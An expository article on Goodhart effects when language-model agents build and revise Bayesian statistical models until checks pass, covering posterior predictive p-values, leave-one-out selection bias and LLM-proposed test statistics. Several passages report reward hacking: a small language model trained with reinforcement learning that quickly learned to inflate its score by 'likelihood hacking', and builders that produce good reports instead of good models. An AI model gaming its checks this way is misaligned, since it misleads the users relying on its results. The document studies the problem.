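# Goodhart effects when automated model builders revise until diagnostics pass

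## What does an automated model builder do, and what is it trying to pass?

An automated model builder is a program, usually a language-model agent, that proposes statistical models, fits them to data, checks them and revises them without a person at each step. A check is any test or score used to judge a model. Statisticians have followed the same cycle by hand for decades, but they decide what to do with the results of each check, whereas an automated builder uses those results directly to write the next model. This can lead to the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is used as a target. A builder that revises until its checks pass may produce a better model, or one that passes but still has the same faults.

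### One small model

A probabilistic model is a joint probability distribution over quantities that an analyst can observe and quantities that stay hidden. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, use a regression with one unknown, the slope β. Before any data arrive, β has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, called the prior. Given β and an input x, the outcome y has a normal distribution with mean βx and standard deviation 1. The likelihood is the density of this second distribution as a function of β, with y fixed at the observed values.

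Suppose the data are three points: y is 1.5 at x = 1, 1.5 at x = 2, and 4 at x = 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

p(β | y) ∝ p(β) · p(y | β)

The outcome is the posterior, the distribution of the slope in the light of the data. Here it is a normal distribution with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.26. The posterior predictive distribution goes one step further and gives the probability of a new observation, averaged over the slopes that remain plausible:

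p(y_new | y) = ∫ p(y_new | β) · p(β | y) dβ

At x = 4, the predictive distribution for y has mean 4.4 and standard deviation 1.44. The standard deviation combines the noise in y with the remaining uncertainty about β. A related quantity, the marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It is the density that the whole model assigns to the observed data, and some builders use it as a score.

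All this arithmetic can be done whether or not a straight line suits the data. Similarly, *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat* (Blei, 2014) notes that a model that sorts data into clusters yields a posterior for any dataset, even one that clusters describe poorly. The model therefore has to be tested some other way.

A probabilistic program is a model written as code. One statement samples the parameter β from its prior, another scores the data y under the likelihood, and an inference engine works out the posterior. Stan and PyMC are two widely used languages for writing these programs. Most models have no simple formula for the posterior, so the engine usually relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a set of random walks ("chains") through the possible parameter values whose long-run positions follow the posterior. This setup is useful for automation because a language model can write the code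 and existing software can do the fitting.

### Box's loop, by hand and by machine

Box's loop is Blei's name for a cycle in which an analyst builds a simple model, computes its posterior, tests the fitted model against the data, and then either uses the model or revises it and repeats the cycle. He presents the loop as a revival of ideas that the statistician George Box and his collaborators published from 1962 onward. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) model golf putts, starting with a standard logistic regression. They replace it with a model built from first principles, test that model on new data, then add a term for how hard the player hits the ball and finally a fudge factor. They regard hopelessly wrong models as unavoidable steps on the way to useful ones.

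Earlier attempts to automate the loop needed a lot of expert preparation. For the Automatic Statistician of 2013, for example, people first wrote a small language of building blocks for time-series models and a search procedure for combining them. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) gave both jobs to a language model, the vision version of GPT-4.

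1. The language model, in the role of modeller, receives the data as a table or a plot, a short description of the data, the code of the three best earlier programs and a written note from the last round of criticism. The prompt tells it to reflect on the data, sketch an approach and state its hypotheses before it writes code. It then proposes eight PyMC programs.
2. PyMC fits each program. The language model plays no part in this step.
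3. Software computes a cross-validated score for each program, along with the mean and variance of its posterior predictive distribution.
4. The language model, now in the role of domain expert, receives the better programs with these numbers and the data, and writes feedback in ordinary words, such as a suggestion to try a particular growth curve. The feedback and the best programs go into the next prompt.

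Three rounds of this produce at most 24 programs per dataset. When GPT-4 wrote the programs, between 70 and 78 percent ran well enough to get a score. The system matched human experts' programs on nine of twelve datasets, counting simulated versions and versions without descriptive labels.

For one of those results, Li and colleagues simulated lengths of dugongs (sea cows) from the growth equation in the expert's program. The language model's program scored 57.4 against the expert's 50.0, where higher is better. They class the gap as not significant, but the extra points can't come from a truer equation, because the expert's equation generated the data. Chance could explain the gap, and so could the priors. On the real dugong data, the language model set its upper limit for adult length after looking at the lengths in the dataset. A prior set that way already reflects the data on which the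 score is supposed to test the model.

The loop has since become common enough that *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reimplements it, with changes, as a baseline for a newer system. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) gives the whole loop to a general-purpose coding agent, which gets a held-out score and the sampler's warnings as feedback.

### What the builder has to pass

The checks in these systems fall into three families. A posterior predictive check simulates many datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one on some test statistic, a single number computed from a dataset. In the small regression, the statistic could be the largest y, which is 4 in the real data. If almost none of the simulated datasets reached 4, the model would be missing something. Gelman and colleagues find no general rule for choosing the statistic. They recommend "severe tests", the philosopher Deborah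 Mayo's term for checks that would probably fail if the model gave misleading answers to the questions that matter. They also warn that these checks can be too optimistic because they test the model on the same data used to fit it.

Held-out scores deal with that objection by measuring how well the model predicts data that were left out of the fit. The usual measure is the negative log predictive density (NLPD), where lower is better. Li and colleagues report the same kind of quantity with its sign reversed. Cross-validation repeats this process with different parts of the data left out. Leave-one-out cross-validation omits each observation in turn, and software can approximate the result without refitting the model every time.

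Convergence diagnostics check the computation. R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain and is near 1 when the chains agree. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws the chains are worth, and divergences flag places where the sampler's numerical steps broke down. Every program in the results table of Li and colleagues had an R-hat of at most 1.01. This is evidence that the chains found the posterior of each model as written, but the model itself may still be bad. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) therefore treats criticism of the inference as a separate stage that comes before criticism of the fitted model.

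A check is visible if the builder sees its result and can use it when revising. With a withheld check, the builder sees neither the check nor its data, and someone applies it only after the builder has finished. In Li and colleagues' loop, all the scores and predictive summaries are visible.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) start from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In their analysis, which form applies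 depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that produce the collapse. It uses G for the true goal and M for the metric that stands in for it. In model building, G might be how well a model describes the process behind the data, and M might be a check.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variant. The metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high M partly selects for lucky noise. If 24 models predict equally well and each one's held-out score carries independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the top-scoring model will appear, on average, about 0.04 better than it is. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat ("just use Bayes"). Both can be right,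 because shrinking the winner's score toward the average can give a fair estimate of its performance but doesn't reveal which model is really the best.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Li and colleagues report an example, though they don't call it that. Their system modelled counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura from 1964 to 2003. With descriptive labels, it chose a logistic growth curve, which can't follow the early fall in the population. Without labels, it chose a quartic polynomial and matched the performance of the expert's program. Among the usual growth curves, a better score on these forty counts is decent evidence of a better account of the population. But a quartic rises or falls steeply beyond the data, and its leave-one-out score gives almost no information about the next decade.

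Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a metric, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the link between the metric and what it is meant to measure. Convergence diagnostics are vulnerable to this. Gelman and colleagues cite a "folk theorem" of statistical computing that trouble with the computation is often a symptom of trouble with the model. A builder can remove the symptom by tightening a prior or fixing a parameter until R-hat drops. If the tighter prior reflects real knowledge, this corrects the model. Otherwise the fault remains and the diagnostic no longer detects it. Gelman and colleagues warn that "[h]aphazardly tweaking the model until computational problems disappear is dangerous".

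Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who sets a metric and an agent whose aims differ from theirs. Sometimes the incentive itself creates that difference. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A user who rewards a builder for its reported score creates a similar incentive, and the builder may learn to produce good reports instead of good models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned reward, describes its models as too weak for adversarial strategies. By 2026, Karwowski and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write PyMC programs, and it found ways to inflate its score within the first few training steps.

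They classify that behaviour as extremal Goodhart, although it could also be a cobra effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions. The variants overlap, and a user who knows which variant applies doesn't always know what to do about it.

### Three ways to pass with a wrong model

Someone who has to decide whether a passed check means anything will find it more practical to ask how the pass can go wrong and what would reveal the problem. A pass can go wrong in three main ways.

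One problem is selection on noise. The check is relevant and the software computes it correctly, but the data are finite, and the builder keeps whichever model happened to do well on them. Selection-induced bias is the difference between the chosen model's measured score and its true performance, and testing the model on a fresh sample exposes it. When the builder designs each new model after seeing earlier scores on the same data, this bias can build up from round to round, which is called adaptive overfitting.

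An untested error is a fault that none of the visible checks can detect, even on a fresh sample. Suppose that in the small regression the real spread of y grows with x, but the model fixes it at 1, which is too wide at one end and too narrow at the other. A check on the average of y will usually pass, both on this year's data and on next year's. Li and colleagues chose their criticism statistics in advance, mainly residuals and the posterior predictive mean, and explain that simple statistics were enough for one-dimensional datasets. In a longer series, though, neighbouring years could depend on each other without changing any year's mean or variance. Gelman and colleagues describe similar gaps in the standard tools. A model that overfits every observed value passes a predictive check, and cross-validation relies on assumptions about independence and stability that it can't confirm. Only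 a different check or knowledge from outside the data helps with such faults.

Score corruption raises the reported score by changing how the program computes it, while the predictions stay the same or get worse. This is possible because, in many builders, the score is computed from a likelihood that the model's own code supplies. Suppose the builder replaces the normal curve in the small regression with the sum of two identical normal curves, without halving them. Each observation's likelihood doubles, so the log score rises by 0.69 per observation, but the posterior for the slope doesn't change. Karwowski and colleagues use the term "likelihood hacking" for such cases, where the likelihoods a program reports don't come from a properly normalised distribution over the data. Reading the code or recomputing the score independently can reveal the problem.

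### Why nobody has to cheat

None of these routes requires a builder that intends to deceive. In every comparison, noise favours some model by chance. An untested error survives because nothing in the loop penalises it. Even the missing halves in the last example could be an honest mistake by someone who wanted a mixture of two curves, and a procedure that keeps the best-scoring programs will keep that mistake.

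Human analysts face the same difficulty, which Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call the garden of forking paths. An analyst who runs a single analysis in good faith would often have run a different one if the data had come out differently. Gelman and colleagues describe how this happens in model checking. When a predictive check shows a problem with one model, the analyst moves to a second, but with other data the first would have passed and the analyst would have kept it. Neither the prior nor the likelihood includes that step. In 2020, their election forecast for *The Economist* gave Joe Biden a 99 percent chance of winning the national vote, which looked too high. They went back, found real bugs, made improvements and arrived at 98 percent. They admit that they might never have gone back to check if the number hadn't looked odd.

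When a good model fails a check by bad luck, the builder just revises it again, but when a bad model passes, the loop stops and that model becomes the result. So the longer a builder keeps revising, the more chances it has to end on a false pass.

Worries about building models iteratively are old. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) traces the discussion back to work by Box, Edward Leamer and John Tukey between 1976 and 1980. Automation has made revision much faster. A person might try a handful of models in a week, whereas most fits in AutoStan took seconds to minutes on a laptop. Manheim and Garrabrant expect Goodhart effects to matter more as more optimisation goes into the metric, and rough arithmetic suggests that some routes to these effects grow faster than others. With independent normal noise, the best of 24 equally good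 models looks about 1.95 standard deviations too good, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. But if one proposal in a hundred contains an undetected fault that lifts it above every sound model, the chance of at least one such proposal is about 21 percent in 24 tries and close to certainty in 1,000. Real proposals resemble one another, which lowers these chances, but a language model that reads earlier scores will favour whatever raised them, which probably raises the chances.

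Gelman and colleagues give a good defence of iterative work when people do it. They argue that a model that has survived severe tests is often more trustworthy than a preregistered model that nobody has tested. They also believe that their workflow avoids the worst overfitting, because it doesn't search for the best-fitting model and because the analyst takes the time to understand and justify each change. Li and colleagues instead define their builder's task as finding the program that maximises a score. Their prompt requires the language model to state its hypotheses before it writes any code, which keeps some of the analyst's practice of justifying changes, but programs advance to the next round on their scores alone.

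## How can a wrong model pass a posterior predictive check?

A posterior predictive check usually ends in a single number, the posterior predictive p-value:

p = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫ Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | θ) · p(θ | y) dθ

Here y is the observed data, y_rep is a simulated dataset of the same size, θ is the model's parameters and T is the test statistic. If p is near 0, T for the simulated datasets rarely reaches its observed value, and if p is near 1, it nearly always does. Either extreme suggests misfit. A value in between usually counts as a pass.

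We can use simulation instead of computing the integral. In the regression with three data points, for example, the slope's posterior has mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.26, and we can define T as the largest y.

1. Draw a slope from the posterior, say 1.3.
2. Simulate an outcome at each of x = 1, 2 and 3 by adding standard normal noise to 1.3x.
3. Record the largest of the three outcomes.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and count how often the largest outcome is at least 4, the value in the real data.

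About 32 percent of the simulated datasets reach 4, so p is 0.32 and the model passes. But the observed 4 also helped to set the slope, which statisticians call the double use of the data. With a slope estimated from the first two points alone, only about 15 percent of the simulated datasets would reach 4.

### A check that always gives 0.5

With some statistics, the double use leaves nothing to test. Suppose a model treats n observations as independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ, and gives μ a flat prior. The posterior for μ is then normal, with mean ȳ (the sample mean) and variance σ²/n. A simulated dataset has its own sampling noise on top of that, so its mean has the distribution

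ȳ_rep | y ~ Normal(ȳ, 2σ²/n)

This distribution is symmetric around ȳ. If T is the sample mean, half of the simulated datasets have a mean above the observed one, so p is exactly 0.5 whatever the data are.

In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) work through the same case with a normal prior. They compare normal data with data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. As the sample grows, p approaches 0.5 in both cases. This happens because the check only measures how close the posterior mean is to the sample mean, and under this model the two converge wherever the data came from. A different statistic, such as the maximum, could expose the Cauchy data. But the mean is used in practice, and Moran and colleagues cite a standard textbook that checks a normal model with it.

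Their second example more closely resembles an automated builder that keeps adding predictors. They fit a regression with 100 predictors to 50 observations and vary how tightly the prior constrains the coefficients. A loose prior lets the model overfit badly, yet the p-value for the average squared residual stays near 0.5 for every prior they try.

### How strongly p-values bunch around 0.5

Most statistics fall somewhere between useless and fully informative. In *Posterior Predictive p-Values*, Meng (1994) studied how often a check rejects a correct model when the parameters are drawn from the prior and the data from the model. A check that rejects whenever p is below α rejects a correct model less than α of the time in many cases, and never more than 2α of the time. These checks are usually lenient, and can be extremely so, but *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014)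 adds that rejection rates above α can occur in practice.

*P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) gives an example with four observations. The model is a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown spread, and the statistic is the distance of the sample mean from zero. The posterior predictive p-value never drops below 0.12, however many standard deviations the sample mean lies from zero. A sample mean far from zero raises the estimated spread, and a distant mean is unsurprising when the spread is large. An ordinary t-test avoids this problem because it measures the spread around the sample mean.

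Bayarri and Berger propose a partial posterior predictive p-value, which removes the statistic's contribution from the posterior before simulating. In this example it reproduces the t-test exactly. But it is harder to compute, and the analyst has to redo the calculation for each statistic.

A general formula for large samples comes from Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*. For statistics that are roughly normal in large samples, a correct model has p ≈ 1 − Φ(Q), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Q is normal with mean 0 and variance

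τ² = (σ² − Ω) / (σ² + Ω)

Here σ² is the variance of the statistic (suitably scaled for sample size), and Ω is the part of that variance shared with the parameter estimates. Ω appears twice because using the data twice has two effects. Fitting pulls the predictions toward the observed value, which shrinks the gap between them, and uncertainty about the parameters widens the spread of simulated values used to judge that gap. If the statistic shares no variance with the estimates, τ² is 1 and p is uniform between 0 and 1, as in an ordinary test. If it shares all of its variance, as the sample mean does above, τ² is 0 and p is always 0.5.

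Robins and colleagues give the example of a regression that leaves out a predictor. The statistic measures how strongly the outcome is associated with the missing predictor, and the result depends on the correlation between that predictor and the one already in the model. The percentages below, derived from their formula, are the chances that a correct model gets a p-value this low.

| What the check measures | p below 0.05 | p below 0.25 |
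|---|---|---|
| Missing predictor, correlation 0 | 5% | 25% |
| Missing predictor, correlation 0.5 | 1.7% | 19% |
| 5th percentile of a normal sample | 0.16% | 11% |
| Missing predictor, correlation 0.9 | 0.00002% | 1.9% |
| Missing predictor, correlation 0.99 | practically never | practically never |

A p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable in the first row and overwhelming evidence against the model in the last. Robins and colleagues compare reading such a p-value to hearing that the temperature is 30 degrees without being told the scale. Analysts seldom report the correlation, and most readers couldn't use it to convert the p-value anyway. A fixed rule such as "pass if p is between 0.05 and 0.95" is easy to put in an agent's instructions, but it is stricter for some statistics than for others.

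Recalibrating the p-value doesn't always expose a wrong model. Recalibration runs the whole check on many datasets simulated from the model, then measures the real p-value against the simulated ones. This helps when the statistic still carries some information that the fit hasn't used. But when Moran and colleagues compared normal and Cauchy data, they found that the recalibrated p-value was uniform for both, so it rejected the wrong model no more often than the right one. Recalibration also missed the overfitting in their regression with 100 predictors. They propose computing the statistic on data held out of the fit.

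### Gelman's reply

Andrew Gelman, who helped develop these checks, thinks the complaint is based on a misunderstanding of their purpose. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), he recalls that several journals rejected his paper with Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern on the method before it appeared in 1996, and that people have disputed the method's "so-called miscalibration" ever since.

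Gelman (2013) writes in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* that he wants to know whether a model's predictions disagree with the data in some way that matters. He has no interest in the chance of rejecting a false model, because all his models are false and enough data would reject any of them. A p-value of 0.4 means that, if the model is right, the statistic has a 40 percent chance of being higher in new data than in the observed data, which is usable information whether or not p-values are uniformly distributed.

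Gelman's first example is a single observation y from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, where the prior for the mean is centred on 0 with standard deviation 100. If y is 500, the posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, so the model passes easily, while a version recalibrated against the prior is 0.0000003. The recalibrated value is tiny because y is far from what the prior predicts, but Gelman prefers the first value because the prior barely affects the posterior. The posterior for the mean is centred on 499.95, which is a good estimate, and changing the prior's standard deviation from 50 to 5,000 hardly moves it.

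Gelman concedes that the check fails in his second example. The data are modeled as 1,000 normal observations, but only 10 are available. The analyst fills in the other 990 with draws from the fitted model and checks the skewness of all 1,000 values. Even if the 10 real observations are plainly skewed, the 990 imputed ones outweigh them, and the p-value stays near 0.5. Gelman advises against using statistics that depend heavily on quantities the model has filled in. An automated builder that writes models with hidden variables can easily end up with such statistics.

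His reply is convincing when an analyst picks a statistic because it bears on the model's purpose. If only the average matters, a model that gets the average right should pass. But the reply depends on someone knowing what each check could have revealed. A builder that only has to report passes gains as much from a check its model couldn't fail as from a severe one.

Revision can also create checks that a wrong model can pass. When a model fails on some statistic, the natural repair is to add a parameter that controls it. The next fit estimates that parameter from the data, so the statistic shares much of its variation with the estimates and the posterior predictive p-value moves toward 0.5. This happens whether the new parameter describes the real cause of the misfit or merely absorbs it.

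### A pass on every check, and the wrong answer for both groups

Suppose a dataset holds 100 counts, such as the number of visits per patient, with 50 from each of two groups. The counts follow a Poisson distribution within each group, with a rate of 2 in group A and 8 in group B. The pooled mean is 5 and the pooled variance is 14. A Poisson variance equals its mean, so the variances within the groups average 5. The difference between the groups adds 3² = 9, because each rate is 3 away from the pooled mean.

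A builder that ignores the groups starts with one Poisson distribution of mean 5, which implies a variance of 5. With 100 counts, the observed variance of 14 is more than eleven standard deviations too high, so the variance check correctly fails.

The textbook remedy for counts that vary too much is the negative binomial distribution, which adds a dispersion parameter k and has variance μ + μ²/k. Matching a variance of 14 requires 25/k = 9, so k is about 2.8. The table compares the two fitted models with the values expected from the true process. For simplicity, the parameters are fixed at their fitted values.

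| Statistic | True process | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Variance | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| Share of zeros | 0.068 | 0.007 | 0.057 |
| Mean of group A | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean of group B | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The first two matches are expected, because the fit used the model's two parameters to reproduce the mean and the variance. The share of zeros is a fairer test because no parameter controls it directly. The negative binomial predicts 5.7 zeros in 100 counts and the true process gives 6.8, a difference of less than half a standard deviation. A builder with these three visible checks has gone from a clear failure to passing all three in one revision.

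The model still predicts 5 for every patient, though the average is 2 in group A and 8 in group B. Checking the mean of each group reveals this error. Under the negative binomial, the mean of 50 counts should be 5 with a standard deviation of √(14/50) = 0.53, so each group is off by 5.7 standard deviations. The difference between the two group means is a more sensitive check, because uncertainty about the overall mean cancels out. The difference should be near 0 but is 6, about eight standard deviations away.

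This is an untested error, because the model would pass the same three checks on new counts from the same two groups. More checks of the same kind might have caught the error in this case. The two groups leave a dip in the middle of the pooled counts, so fours and fives make up about 14 percent of the data but 22 percent of the negative binomial's predictions. That gap is two standard deviations with 100 counts and would be clearer with more.

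But a builder could instead fit a mixture of two Poisson distributions, with rates 2 and 8, and still leave out the group variable. That model reproduces the distribution of the pooled counts, so a check that uses only the counts can't detect the omission, however large the sample. The model would still predict an average of 5 for a patient whose group is known. To find the fault, someone has to think of splitting the data by group, and the dataset has to record each patient's group.

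### Letting a language model choose the statistics

Thinking of the right split takes some knowledge of the subject, which a language model may have. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the test statistics.

The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives a description of the dataset and its columns and the code of the model being criticized, but not the data or the predictions. It then writes test statistics as short Python functions (24 in the main experiments). Ordinary software runs each function on the real data and on datasets simulated from the fitted model, and computes the posterior predictive p-values.

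With 24 independent tests at the 5 percent level, a correct model would fail at least one about 71 percent of the time. CriticAL therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies each p-value by 24. A second prompt turns the result into plain-language advice, and a language model receives this advice, the function and the original program, then revises the program. The reviser comes from Li, Fox and Goodman's model-discovery system.

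Li, Vajipey and colleagues first compared CriticAL with a plain language-model critic that saw the data and the predictions but used no significance test. They simulated radon measurements that depended on uranium and the floor of the house, added two irrelevant columns (county and soil), and supplied a starting model that used only uranium. Each critic produced twenty criticisms. CriticAL's filter kept five, four of which correctly reported that radon differed by floor. The plain critic tended to recommend general expansions of the model, and the revised models often included every available column.

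The fifth criticism that survived the filter was that the model failed to capture the range of radon values. This was true, but the criticism contained nothing about the cause, and the reviser responded by adding predictors greedily.

A second experiment measured error rates by pairing simulated datasets with either the correct model or a deliberately wrong one, such as a normal distribution for data with heavier tails or a Poisson for counts that vary too much. Each pair was tested on twenty fresh datasets. The false alarm rate for correct models stayed close to the chosen significance level. At the same false alarm rate, CriticAL found more faults in the wrong models than a fixed check on the mean and variance did. For the heavy-tailed data, it proposed checking kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which a normal model has no parameter to adjust.

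On 36 pairs of real datasets and models written by experts, CriticAL often proposed what the paper calls sliced statistics. For the radon data, one function computed the standard deviation of basement measurements minus that of measurements elsewhere. Such statistics revealed misfits that the pooled versions missed, and this kind of check would expose the negative binomial above. Two language models rated CriticAL's criticisms more transparent than the plain critic's in about 97 percent of comparisons and more useful for revising the model in about 76 percent. Three doctoral students who judged ten of the pairs largely agreed.

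In the last experiment, the reviser acted on the criticisms. The best revised model had a better leave-one-out score than the expert's original, by more than two standard errors, on 82 percent of datasets. Some of the gain may come from selection, since the result for each dataset is the best of several attempts on that same score. CriticAL also beat a critic given only the model's code by more than two standard errors on 53 percent of datasets, but lost to it by that margin on 29 percent, so a fair amount of useful criticism needs no data. Many of the successes came from sliced statistics, for example when the reviser gave each floor its own variance.

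Because the critic saw no predictions, it gave poor advice on transforming the data. This was clearest for a dataset on mesquite bushes, where the model could predict negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. The reviser also sometimes responded to a correct criticism with faulty code. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and a current model would probably propose better statistics and make fewer coding mistakes, but the significance test's guarantees don't depend on the language model.

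### What the significance test covers once a reviser responds

CriticAL's test helps filter out false criticisms. If the language model reports a discrepancy that doesn't exist, the simulated datasets will usually resemble the real one on that statistic, and the filter will drop the criticism. This is useful in a revision loop, because each false criticism could lead the model builder to add something the statistical model doesn't need.

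The correction makes the opposite error, a false pass, more likely. A statistic with a p-value of 0.01 would be significant if the critic had proposed it alone, but as one of 24 its adjusted value is 0.24. Adding irrelevant statistics to the list therefore makes a bad model more likely to pass. The p-values also already bunch around 0.5, and the correction raises them further. When a model omits a predictor that correlates at 0.9 with one it includes, an unadjusted p-value of 0.25 is strong evidence of a fault, but no correction of this kind will make it significant. The good error rates in the second experiment don't rule this out, because the damaged models there had different faults, such as thin tails, that a well-chosen statistic can detect.

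Li, Vajipey and colleagues raised the cutoff to 0.15 for the revision experiment, arguing that weaker discrepancies can still lead to better models. They chose that figure after looking at the distribution of the adjusted p-values, which is reasonable when the aim is to generate ideas for revision. However, the cutoff can then no longer be read as an error rate fixed in advance.

Once the reviser has read the function, the statistic becomes a visible check. A reviser that learns that the spread differs by floor can give each floor its own variance. This may well improve the model, but rerunning the same function gives very weak evidence that the repair is right, because the p-value will now be near 0.5 almost automatically, even if the real cause was something else that happens to vary by floor.

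Repeated rounds of testing increase the chance of a false alarm, a problem CriticAL's experiments avoid by stopping after one round. The Bonferroni correction accounts for testing several statistics within a round, but not for repeating the rounds. If a builder tested at the 5 percent level in each of ten independent rounds, a correct model would face about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) proposes a method that can help control this. It expresses the fitted model through quantities that should be independent and uniform if the model is correct, and tests whether they are. The resulting p-values are uniform for a correct model at any sample size, apart from errors in approximating the posterior. A builder can then use "alpha spending", which sets a total false-alarm probability and divides it among the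 rounds, for example 0.5 percent in each of ten. The method also doesn't depend on picking a few statistics in advance, so it may detect faults that nobody thought to look for. But alpha spending limits only how often the builder rejects a correct model, and a wrong model can still pass in the final round once revisions have removed every misfit the check can detect.

In a more direct test, the critic would write new statistics for the revised model and keep them from the reviser. Li, Vajipey and colleagues instead judged their revisions by leave-one-out score. In the example of the two groups, the negative binomial would rightly score better than the Poisson, because it describes the pooled counts far better. Only a check by group, or a comparison with a model that includes the group variable, would show how much the negative binomial still misses.

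## What happens to a held-out or cross-validated score when it is used to choose among many models?

A held-out score is a nearly unbiased measure of a single model fixed in advance. When a builder uses the score to choose among many models, the winner's score overstates its performance on average. This bias grows with the number of models and the noise in their scores, and it grows much faster when the builder uses each score to design the next model.

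### From log density to leave-one-out score

The log predictive density of an observation is the logarithm of the density that a model gives it after fitting to other data. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, measure a model by its expected log predictive density (elpd) over a new dataset of n observations:

elpd = Σᵢ ∫ p_true(ỹᵢ) · log p(ỹᵢ | y) dỹᵢ

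Nobody can compute this, because p_true, the real process behind the data, is unknown. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates it from the data at hand:

elpd_loo = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Here y₋ᵢ is the dataset without observation i. The elpd is a total, and higher values are better. Dividing it by n and changing the sign gives the NLPD.

The three-point regression shows the calculation. When fitted to the first two points alone, the model predicts 2.25 at x = 3 with a standard deviation of 1.58, so the observed value of 4 gets a log density of −1.99. Leaving out each of the other points in turn gives −1.04 and −1.41. The three log densities sum to −4.44, which is an NLPD of 1.48 per point. Scoring the model on the three points it was fitted to would give 1.19, which is too optimistic.

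Exact leave-one-out needs n separate fits. Importance sampling avoids them by reusing the S posterior draws θ₁, …, θ_S from the full fit and giving each a weight of 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ). Draws that explain yᵢ badly get more weight, as they would if yᵢ had never been in the data. The estimate simplifies to

p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) ≈ S / Σₛ [1 / p(yᵢ | θₛ)]

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a few draws give yᵢ almost no density, because their weights then dominate the rest. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed values. Users can also tell from the shape of the fitted distribution when the tail is too heavy for the estimate to be reliable.

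PSIS makes the score fast enough to compute for every model in a loop. McLatchie and Vehtari attribute most of the noise in these scores to the finite data, not to the approximation, so refitting the model n times instead of using PSIS would leave most of that noise in place.

### How good the best of K equal models looks

Suppose K models have the same true elpd, and each measured score equals that value plus an independent normal error with standard error σ. The winner is the model with the largest error. The chance that all K errors fall below zσ is Φ(z)^K, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density, so the winner's error is on average

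σ · ∫ z · K · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

The integral is 0.56 for K = 2, 1.54 for K = 10 and 2.51 for K = 100. The best of ten equally good models therefore looks about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, and the best of a hundred about 2.5.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all the models are scored on the same observations. An easy test set raises every score without favoring any one model. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 0.5 standard errors for ten models and 0.8 for a hundred.

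When the models are equally good, choosing the one with the best score does no harm, but the reported score is inflated. When the models differ in quality, noise in the scores can also lead the builder to pick a worse one. McLatchie and Vehtari distinguish these two problems, and their correction addresses the inflated score.

They first compute each candidate's leave-one-out difference from a baseline model. Then they treat the differences as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, as they would be if no candidate beat the baseline, and estimate its spread σ̂ from the upper half of the differences, since that is the tail a winner comes from. The largest difference that luck would typically produce is

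S · σ̂, with S = Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5) / K)

S is 1.64 for ten models and 2.58 for a hundred, which is deliberately conservative and slightly above the exact averages. If the best candidate's lead is smaller than S · σ̂, the candidates count as practically equivalent. In a simulation where no candidate was better than the baseline, the formula closely matched the winner's average lead over 100 repetitions.

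To correct a score, McLatchie and Vehtari subtract 1.5 times S · σ̂ from it. They use 1.5 rather than 1 because cross-validation scores tend to be best on datasets where the model will actually predict worse than usual. They base this factor on a correlation of about −0.8 that another researcher found in a single example, and they admit that the factor is a heuristic.

In their experiments, the bias was negligible with two candidates. With a hundred candidates and 100 observations, it stayed too large to ignore until the one useful predictor had a coefficient of about 0.3, with the outcome scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Even then, the models that won by luck predicted new data nearly as well as the best one. A better prior also helps, because models with strongly regularised coefficients make similar predictions, which leaves less room for one to win by luck.

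For a choice between two models, McLatchie and Vehtari consider a lead of more than 4 in total elpd safe. For smaller leads, the usual standard error tends to be too small, so the ratio of the lead to its standard error can also mislead. They recommend averaging the models instead of choosing one when many candidates have similar scores.

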